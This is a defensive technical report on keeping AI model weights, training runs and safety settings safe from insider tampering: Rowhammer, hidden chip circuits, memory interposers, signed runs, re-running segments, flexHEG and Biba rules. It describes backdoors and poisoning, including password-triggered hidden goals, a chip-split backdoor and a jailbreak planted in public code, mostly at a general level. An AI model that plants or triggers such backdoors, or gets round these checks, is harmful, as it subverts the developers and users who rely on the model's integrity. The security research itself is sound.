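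The largest AI models usually run on server GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Lin and colleagues saw no flips on the HBM cards they tested. They do not consider these cards immune, because an attacker who found a way to flip three bits could exploit the same weakness in the cards' error correction. For now, the attack is most relevant to smaller models on shared workstation cards, where an engineer with permission to run one job could alter a colleague's model.

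### A chip with a hidden circuit

The weights in memory can also be correct while the chip computes the wrong answer. HAMLOCK, an attack that researchers demonstrated on image classifiers, divides a backdoor between the model and the chip. The attacker trains the model so that a few of its neurons give unusually high values when a trigger appears in an image. A hidden circuit in the chip detects those values and changes the final answer. The classifiers gave the attacker's answer almost every time the trigger appeared, and their accuracy on other images barely changed.

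Inspectors who examine the weights find no complete backdoor, because the part that changes the answer is in the chip. A hash check does not help if the attacker adjusts the neurons during training, before anyone signs the model. Re-reading the weights from memory every second would also show nothing wrong.

The attack requires someone who can alter the chip's design or manufacture and someone who can influence the model's training. Most of a developer's staff could not arrange this, but a company that designs its own AI processors employs people of both kinds. Secure boot and attestation do not reveal the circuit, since both depend on the chip's hardware being what its maker intended. A developer could detect it by running the same inputs on processors from different makers and comparing the answers, but only if one of the inputs contained the trigger.

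### A technician with the server open

TEEs encrypt the data that a server's processor stores in main memory, which consists of separate modules on the circuit board. A technician can place a small board called an interposer between a module and its socket to observe or redirect the data passing through. Academic researchers published three such attacks in 2025.

WireTap and TEE.fail exploited a weakness in the encryption. The processors always encrypted the same data at the same address in the same way, which saved time and space but let an observer recognise repeated values without decrypting them. From these patterns, the researchers recovered the processors' attestation keys. WireTap worked on Intel servers with older DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5 memory and to newer TEEs from Intel and AMD.

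Battering RAM uses an interposer that behaves like ordinary wiring while the server starts and passes the memory checks. Later, the interposer redirects some of the processor's reads and writes to other addresses, which lets the attacker replace encrypted data or restore old versions of it.

A stolen attestation key is worse than a single altered server because it lets a technician forge reports from any computer. The technician can sign a report that an approved loader is running in a genuine TEE when the machine is actually running a poisoned model with no protection. Because the signature is valid for a genuine processor, users' software would accept the report and send its questions to that machine, and a key service would release the keys for the developer's weights.

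Intel and AMD responded that such physical attacks are outside the scope of their TEEs. Stopping a data-centre technician therefore depends on locks, cameras and rules about working in pairs. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that TEEs offer some security but that their makers did not build them for sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries. A developer can limit the damage by keeping a list of the processors it has installed and rejecting reports from any others. The technician would then have to steal a key from one of the developer's own servers, but already has physical access to them.

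### Encrypting memory and checking it

As with encrypted files, people can change encrypted memory without being able to read it. Many processors encrypt each 16-byte block of main memory separately. Changing one encrypted bit scrambles the whole block when the processor decrypts it. If each weight takes up two bytes, this replaces eight weights with random numbers. An attacker can easily sabotage a model this way, but subverting it is difficult because they cannot choose the new values. They can also copy an old encrypted block back to the same address, and it will decrypt correctly.

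Hardware can detect altered data by storing an authentication tag with each piece of memory, as authenticated encryption does for files, and checking the tag at every read. Lin and colleagues note that integrity checks on memory would also detect Rowhammer and prevent their own attacks. The check still passes if someone restores old data together with its old tag. To detect this, the processor needs a record of which version is current, usually in a hash tree with its root inside the chip. Every write then changes several levels of the tree, which slows the machine down. Intel's first TEE for personal computers had such a tree for a small area of memory, but Intel left it out of the later server version, which protects far more memory.

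Model weights are easier to protect because they do not change while a server is answering users. If the processor chooses a new key each time it loads a model, tags from earlier sessions become useless. If each tag also covers the address, and the hardware allows only one write to each address per session, an attacker has no older version to restore. The processor would then need tags but no tree. With an 8-byte tag for every 4,096 bytes, a terabyte of weights would need about 2 GB of tags.

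NVIDIA does not encrypt the HBM in its H100 server GPU because the memory is inside the processor's package, where a technician cannot easily attach an interposer. But a program that gains control of the GPU's page tables could still write to unprotected weights.

### Hashing the weights again

A developer can shorten the gap by checking the weights repeatedly while the server runs. In the earlier example, eight GPUs that share a terabyte of weights need 1.25 seconds to hash them. Hashing them once an hour would take about 0.03% of the GPUs' time, and once a minute about 2%. If the server answers ten requests a second, up to 36,000 answers from an altered model could reach users before an hourly check detected the change, or up to 600 with a check every minute.

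An insider who knows the schedule can alter the weights after one check and restore them before the next. Random timing prevents the insider from planning around the checks. If checks come on average every *T* minutes, independently of one another, the probability that at least one occurs during an alteration lasting *d* minutes is 1 − e^(−*d*/*T*). For a ten-minute alteration, that is about 15% with hourly checks and over 99.99% with a check every minute. Hourly checks are therefore suited to catching alterations left in place, but would usually miss a brief attack on a particular user.

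An insider could alter any checking program on the server, so the check needs a hardware channel, which is a separate circuit that reads the GPU's memory directly, compares the contents with a protected reference and signs the result. The circuit should be able to read the memory but not write to it. A DPU with general memory access could do the reading, but Eclypsium's attack shows that giving another small computer that access is dangerous.

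Checking the weights from outside the GPU also conflicts with confidentiality. A GPU in confidential mode blocks other devices from reading its protected memory, so an outside checker could not read the weights. The GPU's maker would have to build the checking circuit into the GPU, and an AI developer cannot add one to chips it has already bought.

A different approach is to recompute some of the model's results. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes that a data centre commit in advance to records of its computations. Verifiers then choose random forward passes (single runs of an input through the model) and repeat them on several trusted systems of different designs. This detects a substituted model and could also detect a corrupted chip, because both produce different results.

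Recomputation is less likely to catch a backdoor that is rarely used. If verifiers recompute 1% of requests and an insider uses a backdoor ten times, the chance that they sample at least one of those requests is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. Hashing would find the altered weights whether or not anyone used the backdoor. Different processors also round numbers slightly differently, so verifiers need a tolerance large enough to allow for rounding but too small for an insider to hide a change.

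### Enclosures that erase their keys

None of these checks is reliable if a technician can open the machine and modify the checker. A tamper-responding enclosure detects the attempt and erases the device's keys, as IBM's 4758 security card did in 1997. Without its attestation key, an opened device can no longer pass as genuine, although the technician can still disable it.

Similar enclosures protect hardware security modules, which store the signing keys of banks and certificate authorities. These modules perform fairly simple calculations and produce little heat. An AI server consumes several kilowatts, and the coolant and power lines that pass through its enclosure give an attacker more places to attack. Gekker and colleagues point out that the current US standard for hardware security modules, FIPS 140-3, was not written with nation-state attackers explicitly in mind. They call for protection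 against attacks that use electromagnetic signals or power consumption, as well as against drilling and cutting.

### The secure weight module

Gekker and colleagues propose combining several of these defences in a secure weight module. This device would store a model's weights and perform all computation with them inside a tamper-resistant boundary. Their main concern is theft, but several of the module's features would also prevent modification.

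The module would contain a processor built only to run models, with a short list of permitted operations. It would have no operating system or drivers, so administrators would have no general-purpose software to log in to. They would send inputs and receive outputs through a small, fixed set of commands. The module would also have fewer components that could be compromised. In current TEEs, according to the paper, a single compromised component among dozens can expose the weights. A simpler device might also allow formal verification, a mathematical proof that the design has certain security properties.

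The chip's memory would have a write-once area for the weights and a separate area for inputs, outputs and intermediate values. Fixed pathways would connect the two, so that data could not leak out of the weight store into the other area. Once the module had accepted a set of weights, no program could rewrite them through the normal interface, so the module would use the same weights it had checked.

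A separate runtime integrity monitor would continuously check that the chip was performing only valid operations and raise a fault if it detected anything unusual, such as an attempt to write to the weight store. Unlike hashing the weights again, this would not require reading a terabyte of data.

Some parts have close relatives in existing products, as the table shows.

| Part | Closest thing available today | Still missing |
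|---|---|---|
| Write-once weight store | Taalas's HC1 chip, with 8 billion weights in read-only memory | A store for the largest models, without rewritable adapters |
| Processor that only runs models | Specialised AI chips | One that enforces every restriction in hardware |
| Runtime integrity monitor | Checks during start-up | A circuit that checks operations while the chip runs |
| Tamper-responding enclosure | Hardware security modules | Protection against the most capable states, which leading firms estimate will take 18 months to four years |
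| Attestation and key management | Signed reports from current processors and GPUs | A system that keeps working through firmware updates on large numbers of modules |

Gekker and colleagues think the complete module is several years from production. They suggest it should slow models down by less than 10%, and they expect the processor's design to limit the module's speed more than the security features will. The hardest unsolved problem is a form of theft that the module can't prevent, however well it protects the weights. Someone who can query a model often enough can train an imitation on its answers.

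Insider modification is hardest to prevent when the weights are loaded. The write-once store would protect a poisoned model as firmly as an approved one, so the module would have to check a signed approval before accepting any weights. A developer would also need a way to install new firmware and replace a faulty model, and an insider who controlled that process could use it to make unauthorized changes. The module would not protect the system prompt or any separate classifiers unless its designers included them.

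### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) applies similar ideas to a whole building. It proposes facilities that would run finished models for users and protect those models from the most advanced nation-state attackers. RAND calls this degree of protection Security Level 5, the highest in its framework for securing model weights. Unlike the secure weight module, the proposal explicitly covers the integrity of weights, algorithms and the data users send, as well as their confidentiality.

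The design divides the facility into strictly separated parts. Data diodes, which physically allow data to travel in only one direction, control the traffic between them. In a simple diode, one side has a light source and the other has only a light sensor, so no software command can send anything back. If a diode carries log entries out of the area that runs the model, an administrator who reads the logs cannot send commands in through the same connection. User requests still have to enter somewhere, and RAND proposes formally verified protocols for communication between the parts.

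In RAND's "concept-to-circuit" method, engineers include only the features the facility needs and use formal methods for the most critical components. The set of programs is fixed, which makes an unauthorised change easier to recognise. Physical access is also restricted, so technicians visit the machines less often and have fewer opportunities to fit an interposer. They still need some access to replace failed parts.

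These restrictions make the facility unsuitable for most commercial services, which depend on constant internet access and frequent updates. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It says developers can build such a facility today with proven technologies, while the secure weight module needs new chips. But it recommends starting with detailed design and prototypes, so its claim is about the available components and still needs testing in a working data centre.

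The accelerators may delay that timetable. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart and colleagues, 2026) sets out requirements for the same level of protection and lists whether suitable accelerators will be available in time as an open question. A facility built before they are available would have to run its models on ordinary GPUs and rely on the building to protect the weights in their memory.

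## Protecting training runs and safety settings

Secure data centres of this kind would run finished models, whose weights should not change again. But locking the weights during training would stop the run, because at each step the training program takes a batch of data, calculates how to change every weight to improve the model's answers, and writes the new values.

A hash check doesn't help much either, because nobody knows the correct weights in advance. The hash of the weights at step 400,000 does not exist until the run gets there, and if an insider has altered the weights by then, the program will hash the altered weights. Training the model a second time does not provide a reference. Two honest runs from different random starting weights produce different models, both valid (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026, *SciCheck*).

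What a developer can check is how the weights came about. One training step has the form

(*wₜ₊₁*, *oₜ₊₁*) = *U*(*wₜ*, *oₜ*, *Bₜ*, *c*)

where *w* stands for the weights, *B* for the batch of data and *c* for the training configuration. The optimiser state *o* is a set of running averages that the program uses to decide how far to move each weight. If the starting weights, the batches and the configuration are the approved ones, and the machines apply the update *U* correctly at every step, then the final weights are the ones the approved run should produce. The developer can fix most of the inputs before the run starts. It can only record the weights as they appear, or compute some of them again.

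### What a developer can freeze

| Part of the run | Fixed before the start? | How to protect it |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | Yes | Hash in a signed configuration |
| Hyperparameters | Yes, but engineers may change them during the run | Hash in a signed configuration, with a new signature for each change |
| Reward definitions and behaviour specification | Yes | Hash in a signed configuration |
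| Data collected beforehand | Yes | Root of a hash tree over all the files |
| Starting weights and order of the data | Yes | A short random seed that generates both |
| Data the model generates during training | No | Hash of each batch as it appears |
| Weights and optimiser state | No | Hashes of checkpoints, and re-running parts of the run |

Someone could secretly train a model, present its weights as the random starting point of a new run, and keep an honest record from then on. To prevent this, Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, suggests that every run generate its starting weights from a short seed with a known program, so that anyone can regenerate them. He wrote the proposal for governments checking how companies train large models, but a security team could use much of it to check its own colleagues.

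Reward definitions often rely on a second model to score the answers of the model being trained. If the signed configuration covers only the script that calls this scoring model, an insider can replace the scoring model without changing the script. The signed configuration also has to cover the scoring model's weights and instructions.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers during training and learns from their scores, so much of the data does not exist when the developer signs the configuration. Shavit proposes that developers commit to their data and hyperparameters in advance, but says it is not obvious how to extend this to data that appears during the run.

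Researchers might object that they rarely know the right configuration until they have tried several. In the SciCheck system, researchers experiment freely without recording anything. When they want a run verified, they post a "blueprint" of its dataset, model structure, hyperparameters and procedure before training starts. A large developer could likewise leave its many small experiments unsigned and sign only the large run.

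Engineers also intervene in large runs. They may reduce the size of the training steps when the model's error suddenly jumps, skip a batch that seems to cause trouble, or go back to an earlier checkpoint. In a signed run, each intervention is a new version of the configuration, which states the step at which it takes effect. Emergency fixes need a signature too, because otherwise an insider could carry out an attack by calling it an emergency fix.

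### A signed run from start to finish

A fully signed run combines the signed manifests, attestation and key release that protect finished models:

1. Staff list the code, data, hyperparameters, reward definitions and behaviour specification in a manifest, with a hash for each, and the people with authority to approve the run sign it.
2. Each machine sends an attestation report to a key service, which releases the key to the training data only if the machine's firmware and software are on the approved list.
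3. A small attested program, the launcher, checks the manifest's signature and hashes. It adds the manifest's hash to the machine's measurements and starts the code that the manifest names.
4. The machines generate the starting weights from the seed and compute the first entry of a chain, *R₀* = H(*manifest* ‖ *starting weights*).
5. At each checkpoint, they compute *Rᵢ* = H(*Rᵢ₋₁* ‖ H(*checkpointᵢ*) ‖ H(*dataᵢ*)), where *dataᵢ* is the data they have used since the previous checkpoint. A trusted execution environment (TEE) signs this entry and sends it to a log on other machines, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones.
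6. After an interruption, the launcher resumes from a checkpoint only if its hash matches the latest entry in the log.
7. At the end, the TEE signs a result that contains the hash of the manifest, the last entry of the chain and the hash of the finished weights.

The checkpoint in each entry must include the optimiser state, because an insider who changed only its running averages would still influence the next training steps.

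Large runs stop often, usually because hardware has failed. If a run stops at step 50,000, an administrator could replace the saved checkpoint with a poisoned one before it resumes. Without a hash chain, training would continue from the poisoned weights, and the final model would show no sign of the swap. The chain prevents this because the launcher checks the checkpoint's hash and won't resume the run if it is wrong. If engineers deliberately return to an earlier checkpoint, the log will show two entries with the same predecessor, and someone has to match the second one to a signed change.

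The chain cannot show that the machines calculated correctly between two checkpoints. If an insider changes the weights in GPU memory at step 50,500, the next entry will contain the hash of the changed weights, with a valid signature.

### Atlas and other attested records

Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) built *Atlas*, a prototype that produces this kind of record, at Intel's research laboratory. Atlas runs each stage of development, from data cleaning to deployment, inside a TEE. A program running alongside each stage hashes every input and output file. When the stage finishes, the program uses a key generated in the TEE to sign a record of those hashes and of the system that did the work.

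Each record also contains the hashes of the records for its inputs. Someone examining a fine-tuned model can therefore trace it back to the base model, and from there to the dataset and the program that cleaned it. The researchers store the records in a log that only allows additions, which they built by extending the log of the signing service Sigstore.

Before a stage uses a file, a verification service checks that the expected organisation signed its record and that the hash matches an approved value. It then checks that the recorded operations ran as they should have and traces the file's history as far back as its policy requires. If an insider replaces a dataset between cleaning and training, the training stage should reject it.

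The prototype increased training time by less than 8%, and a companion article, *Building Trust in AI*, gives a range of 6% to 8%, which includes attestation, signatures and log updates. These preliminary results come from two small jobs. One fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, and the other adapted a search-ranking model on Intel's general-purpose processors. They are weak evidence about a run that occupies thousands of GPUs for months, particularly since Spoczynski and colleagues name weak support for attestation on GPUs as one of the main obstacles. Atlas also does not cover physical attacks.

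The design is for companies that outsource work, so it protects against the provider that runs the machines but not against whoever runs the log and the verification service. Inside a single AI developer, one group of administrators might run all three. The developer would have to have a separate team or an outside organisation run the log, or an insider could alter the approved values along with the data.

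*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes commercial versions from the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab. In EQTY Lab's approach, keys in the processor and the GPU sign a record of the software that the machine loads first, and a temporary key signs any code or data that it loads later. The paper notes that such records are hard to falsify but do not stop anyone from training with other software that keeps no records. An insider could do that on spare machines. Signed records therefore protect users only if the servers that run the finished model refuse weights that come without them.

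### Hashes take little space, but snapshots do not

A hash shows that a checkpoint is the original, but nobody can reconstruct the checkpoint from it. To investigate a run later, the developer has to keep the checkpoints themselves, which are large.

Training might, for example, need 14 bytes for each parameter: 2 for the weight in the form that the GPU uses, 4 for a more precise copy, and 4 for each of two running averages. A full snapshot of a model with a trillion parameters would then take up 14 terabytes. Keeping a snapshot of every step in a million-step run would require 14 million terabytes, or 14 exabytes. A 32-byte hash for each step would need only 32 megabytes in total.

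Hashing a snapshot takes only 14 milliseconds if 10,000 GPUs each hash a 1.4-gigabyte share at 100 gigabytes per second. A developer could therefore record a hash at every step but keep a snapshot only every thousand steps, which would reduce storage to 14,000 terabytes.

Nguyen and colleagues reduce storage further by keeping a random selection of checkpoints. The trainer first publishes a single root hash that covers all the checkpoints from one pass through the data. A random draw then selects which segments of the run to check. The trainer keeps the checkpoints for those segments and deletes the others, but cannot alter them without detection because the root is already public. In their tests, this needed 5 to 17 times less storage than keeping every checkpoint. Large language models may go through most of their data only once, so their developers would have to publish roots more than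 once per pass.

Shavit proposes that the chips take the snapshots. The chip's firmware would pause the calculation at random moments, hash the part of the model in the chip's memory, and store the hash where only the firmware can write. The random timing would keep an insider from preparing for a snapshot. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a survey of such methods, estimated that logging weights on the chip was one to five years away.

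### Re-running parts of a run

Someone who has two consecutive checkpoints and the data used between them can repeat that segment of the training run and compare the result with the second checkpoint. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes a scheme where the trainer hashes the data and checkpoints, and a checker later chooses which segments to repeat. The trainer also has to save the state of the random number generator at each checkpoint, or the repeated segment would make different random choices.

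Repeating the whole run would double the cost of training, so the checker repeats only a random part of it. If each segment has a probability *f* of being chosen and an insider has altered *m* segments, the probability that the checker repeats at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *f*)*ᵐ*

With *f* = 5%, the chance of catching an insider is 5% if they altered one segment, 64% if they altered 20, and over 99% if they altered 100.

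That last figure matters most for backdoors, because an insider who trains a poisoned copy of the model elsewhere and writes its weights into GPU memory needs to interfere only once. To have a 95% chance of catching this, the developer would have to repeat 95% of the run.

The insider must at least hide the swap inside a segment. If the weights at the end of one segment differ from those at the start of the next, their hashes differ too, and comparing hashes takes almost no compute. A checker can do this for the entire run and also confirm that the last checkpoint is the model the developer wants to release. Nguyen and colleagues point out that SciCheck currently lacks this comparison, so someone cheating could submit the record of one run with the model from another.

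A developer can also repeat some parts of training more often than others. The final stages, which teach a model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, are usually much shorter than the initial training on general text, so the developer might be able to repeat them in full. An insider could still plant a backdoor earlier in training and hope that it survives the final stages.

Nguyen and colleagues tested random checks in their main experiment with SciCheck by training 1,620 small networks, some honestly and some with tampering, and repeating ten segments of each run. They caught every run in which the attacker had tampered with all the steps, whether by reversing part of the calculation or by mislabelling some of the data. When the attacker skipped the last tenth of the training and invented the record for it, between 31% and 47% of the runs passed, depending on the type of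 network, but none passed when the attacker skipped half. The researchers calculate that they would catch tampering confined to a single segment only 1.5% to 12% of the time.

Repeating the segments took less than 1.5 seconds per run. The full procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing as retraining the network, because the checker also trained a complete network for a statistical comparison. This comparison added little to the detection rate, so repeating the segments accounted for most of the detection. But the largest network tested had about 500,000 parameters, and a trillion-parameter model is around two million times larger. The tests also left out attackers who build records specifically to pass a re-run, and earlier studies found ways to do so with less computing than honest training.

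### Why repeated calculations differ

These comparisons are harder because repeating a segment on GPUs often produces slightly different weights. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. On most computers, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out as 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes out as 0.6. A GPU divides a long sum among thousands of circuits and may combine their results in a different order each time. Each training step starts from the previous step's weights, so the differences grow.

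A changed last digit gives a completely different hash, so the checker has to compare the weights themselves and allow some tolerance. SciCheck calculates the error by dividing the distance between the two results by the distance the weights moved during the segment. An error of 0 means the results are identical, and an error of 1 means they are as far apart as the weights moved during the whole segment. The researchers set the tolerance from the errors they saw when they repeated honest segments.

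For image classifiers, this tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. At the upper end, a segment could end far from the correct weights and still pass. In one test, the attacker computed only the first 35 of a segment's 50 steps, but the segment passed because its error of 0.58 was below the tolerance of 0.65. An insider who needs only a small change to the weights could stay well within a tolerance that large.

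*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a way to remove small numerical differences between machines. The trainer calculates with more digits than the model needs and rounds off the extra ones after each operation. This usually works, but two machines may still round a value differently when it lies close to the boundary between rounding up and down. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded such values, and the auditor follows that record when repeating the calculation. The differences no longer accumulate, so the trainer and auditor can compare hashes of the weights. The trainer has to do this throughout the run, since nobody can add the rounding records afterwards.

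Some developers might prefer slower software that always adds numbers in the same order. Either way, the repeated run should happen on machines that the original run's administrators do not control.

### flexHEG: a proposal for chips that enforce rules

Signed records and re-runs show what happened in a training run. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) would let the chip refuse to carry out a run that breaks a rule. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) proposed them in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a series of papers for ARIA, a British government research agency. They focus mainly on agreements between countries that do not trust each other, so the design assumes that the owner of the chips may want to cheat.

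Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, much simpler chip called the guarantee processor. In the version that Petrie and Aarne consider most robust, all data and instructions would have to pass through a component that the guarantee processor controls. The processor could read this traffic, encrypt whatever leaves the enclosure and block operations that break its rules. It could also repeat a random portion of the AI chip's calculations and compare the results, so the design would not rely on the AI chip being trustworthy. The processor would need about half a percent of the computing power of NVIDIA's Blackwell chip to check one of that chip's 192 computing units.

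The guarantee processor would also issue signed "receipts" stating which data a chip had processed and how, with hashes of the data. The developer could combine receipts from thousands of chips to show how it had produced a set of weights without revealing the weights. Petrie and Aarne, following Shavit, also describe keeping hashes of random memory snapshots in the hardware. In a later audit, the developer would have to produce the matching snapshots, along with the code and data that explain how the model got from one to the next.

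The owner of a flexHEG chip would physically possess it and have full rights on the server, but could not change the chip's rules alone. The guarantee processor would accept new rules only with signatures from a minimum number of named parties, such as three out of five. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its keys and could destroy the AI chip by burning out fuses.

Petrie and colleagues mention that an owner might also accept a rule that it cannot remove for a set period. This is the most useful feature against insiders. An AI developer could set its chips to run large training jobs only if several people or organisations had signed the configuration. Neither a system administrator nor a chief executive who controlled only one signature could get round this rule.

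The guarantee processor could only enforce rules about things it can detect in the calculation. For example, it could confirm that a reward definition has the approved hash, but not detect whether the definition favours answers that flatter one company. Petrie and colleagues say it may be possible to verify that a developer trained a model to follow a particular behaviour specification, but they consider how to do this in practice an open problem.

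The hardware is also not ready yet. The only prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures a chip's power consumption. They estimated that chips with built-in guarantee processors would replace older ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work on them. Replacing the network card in existing servers would be faster, but an attacker could disconnect a separate card more easily than a circuit inside the chip. They also think that nation-states could probably break into the best enclosures available today. A developer's own technician would find this much harder.

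### Safety settings

Even if a training run is signed and the weight file is locked, someone can still change the safety settings, as the edits to Grok's system prompt showed. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, recommends that AI companies prevent anyone from replacing a widely deployed model with one that has different weights or a different prompt. Its author suspects that the leading companies do not yet do this reliably, but offers no audit as evidence.

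The note also describes an attack that uses both. An insider or an outside hacker poisons the training data so that a password makes the model pursue a hidden goal. Months later, an insider adds the password to the system prompt, and every copy of the model that reads the prompt starts to pursue that goal. In the worst case, these copies help develop the next model and pass the goal on to it. The author thinks this could become catastrophic only once AI systems are as good as human experts at AI research. Protecting the prompt would block one way to deliver the password, but the insider could also hide it in a file that the model reads.

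Settings are easier to check for changes than weights because they are much smaller. A server can hash a 10-kilobyte system prompt in well under a millisecond, so it can compare the prompt with a signed version before every request. Checking a terabyte of weights that often would make each user wait.

Frequent changes are the main difficulty. If engineers adjust a classifier's threshold every week and need several signatures each time, they will soon look for a way around the control. One solution is to sign a range of allowed values, such as 0.45 to 0.55. Engineers could then tune the filter within that range but would need a new approval to raise the threshold to 0.99. Petrie and Aarne suggest something similar for flexHEG devices, where changing a parameter within a set range would need fewer signatures than changing the whole system.

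System prompts also contain parts that vary, such as the date or the list of tools the model may use, so no single hash matches every prompt. The developer can instead sign a template with rules for what may go into each gap. A gap for the date is harmless if the server accepts only a valid date there. But if a gap accepts any text, an insider can write new instructions into it, and the template will still match its signature.

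Rollback is a danger here too, because an old prompt may lack a rule that the developer added after an incident. Version counters work better for settings than for model weights, because each service normally has only one current set. The server can therefore reject any version with a lower number than the last. If a new prompt is faulty, staff can sign the old text again with a higher number.

Attestation may not cover the settings at all. The server that runs the model might prove that it has loaded the approved weights and prompt, while the classifier runs on another machine and a third program acts on the classifier's score. An administrator could leave the classifier and its threshold unchanged but modify the third program to ignore high scores or let requests from certain accounts skip the filter.

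The developer can prevent this by requiring every answer to pass through the filter. The model's server would encrypt each answer so that only the attested filter program could decrypt it. That program would then run the classifier on the answer and send it to the user only if the score was within the signed threshold. If someone removed the filter, users would stop receiving answers. The extra step adds some delay, and it makes the filter program as sensitive as the loader that checks the weights.

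Petrie and colleagues propose a stricter version for flexHEG devices. The weights would leave the training cluster only in encrypted form, and only devices that enforce the required safeguards could decrypt them. Receipts from these devices could later show that the safeguards had been active. On current hardware, a developer can approximate this with key release if the list of approved software includes the programs that apply the settings.

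### A correctly signed run on poisoned data

Training can still produce a model with a backdoor even if all of these controls work perfectly. The root of a hash tree shows that nobody has changed the training data since it was signed, but not whether the data was sound at the time. If the data was already poisoned, the signature still verifies, write-once storage preserves the poisoned data, every machine attests correctly, and anyone who repeats a segment of the training run gets the same poisoned weights.

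An attacker does not need much poisoned data to corrupt a model. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by researchers at Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number needed stayed roughly the same even though the larger models trained on more text. Banerjee and Aarne also cite a separate study of 24 models, in which larger models learned harmful behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data faster than smaller ones. The largest model in the Anthropic experiment was far smaller than today's leading models, so applying the figure of 250 to them is an extrapolation.

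If it does hold, reading samples of the data is very unlikely to reveal poisoning. If a training set of 10 billion documents contained 250 poisoned ones, a team that read a million documents chosen at random would have about a 2.5% chance of coming across even one, and might not recognise it.

The attacker may not need to be an insider either. In 2025, a security researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories. According to Banerjee and Aarne, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on this text, and users could then bypass the model's safety training. A signed list of DeepSeek's training data would have included Pliny's text, with a correct hash.

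An insider can also add documents before anyone signs the data list, and may know which documents the company's filters remove. Forethought therefore suggests keeping the details of the filters from most staff. It also raises the possibility of poisoned data that looks harmless. An attacker with a copy of the half-trained model could give the copy a secret loyalty, work out how its weights differ from the original's, and search for ordinary-looking text that pushes the original in the same direction. Forethought presents this as a research question, and it may not be possible yet. It suggests that companies treat data created in the middle of a run with extra suspicion.

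A signed data list is still useful against poisoning. Without one, an insider can add documents that appear in no record, and an investigator has nothing to search. Forethought's preferred plan for AI companies includes a tamper-proof record of all training data, partly so that auditors can use it when they test the finished model. Auditors need this help because their tests can miss a secret loyalty. According to the January 2026 note, tests of a model's answers could probably catch one, but when Lamerton and Roger planted a narrow one, their audits mostly missed it. If a backdoor is discovered, a complete record lets the developer search for the documents that caused it, see who added them, and find every other model that trained on them.

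## Who may authorise a change

A signed training run can still produce a poisoned model if the people who approved the data missed the poisoned examples or added them. Firmware, weights and safety settings share this weakness because the hardware accepts anything with the right signature, so the protection can be no better than the arrangements for signing.

The case for using hardware against insiders comes down to a short argument:

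1. Anyone who administers a software control can alter it.
2. A hardware check accepts a change only if it carries a signature that matches the device's verification key.
3. Therefore, insiders cannot make unauthorised changes.

MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which Kenneth Biba wrote for the US Air Force, describes how some users of the Multics operating system could give themselves permission to change files. Each file had a list of the users who could change it, stored in the directory above the file. Anyone who could modify the directory could add their own name to the list, and could do the same for everything further down. A modern company can require a second engineer to approve any change to its access rules, but somebody administers the software that enforces this requirement too. So at least one insider, though perhaps only one or two, can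 usually get round a software control.

The claim about hardware holds if the device works as its designers intended. Some Supermicro controllers did not, because their signature check could miss the code that would later run.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion depends on what "unauthorised" means. If every validly signed change counts as authorised, the conclusion is true by definition, but it does not rule out changes by a thief who has the signing key. If an authorised change is one that the company approved under its own rules, a signature is only evidence of approval. The conclusion then follows only if we also assume that no insider can bypass those rules by controlling the signing key, the approved list or the firmware update path.

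Many companies sign software through an automatic service, and an engineer who can submit files to that service can get a harmful one signed without having a copy of the signing key. A key service releases keys to any software on the approved list, so an insider who can add an entry can get keys released to harmful software without forging anything.

Whoever controls firmware updates can install a version with a different key or no check. In the flexHEG proposal for chips that enforce rules, Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip could stop working unless its owner regularly installs an update, for example every three months. This would spread security fixes quickly, but it would also let whoever signs the updates change the rules on every chip within that period, or disable the chips by withholding an update. The designers leave open who should have this power, with options ranging from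 the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states.

The argument therefore holds for a system administrator who controls none of these things, but not for a person whose signature alone is enough, or for an executive who can order that person to sign. Whether it holds for an AI agent depends on which accounts the agent can use.

### Biba's rules applied to a weight release

Biba's report also contains one of the earliest formal rules for who may write to what. It gives each file and each running program an integrity level. Under its "strict integrity policy", a program may write only to files at or below its own level and read only files at or above it. A program may also call only other programs at or below its own level.

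The rule on writing protects important files from less trusted programs. The rule on reading keeps unreliable data away from trusted programs, which might otherwise copy it into an important file. If a program *s* copies data from file *o₁* to file *o₂*, the two rules give *i*(*o₂*) ≤ *i*(*s*) ≤ *i*(*o₁*), so no series of copies can carry data to a higher integrity level.

Suppose a developer puts released weights at level 3, reviewed code at level 2, and experimental files and text from the web at level 1. An engineer's experiment at level 1 can read the released weights but cannot overwrite them. The release program runs at level 3 and cannot read the engineer's files, so a release manager cannot install a poisoned checkpoint by mistake.

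The same rules would also prevent every legitimate release. Language models learn from web text, which is level 1. A program that reads level 1 files must itself run at level 1 and can write only to level 1, so the weights it produces would stay at that level however good they were. To approve them for release, someone has to raise their level, a decision the rules do not cover. The MITRE report leaves the assignment of levels to an authority outside the computer, and its guarantee holds only if that authority assigns them properly.

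The report also describes a looser "ring policy", which restricts writing but lets programs read anything. Each program must then check what it reads. This policy is closer to a workable release process, in which a trusted program reads a candidate checkpoint, checks its approvals and copies it into the protected store.

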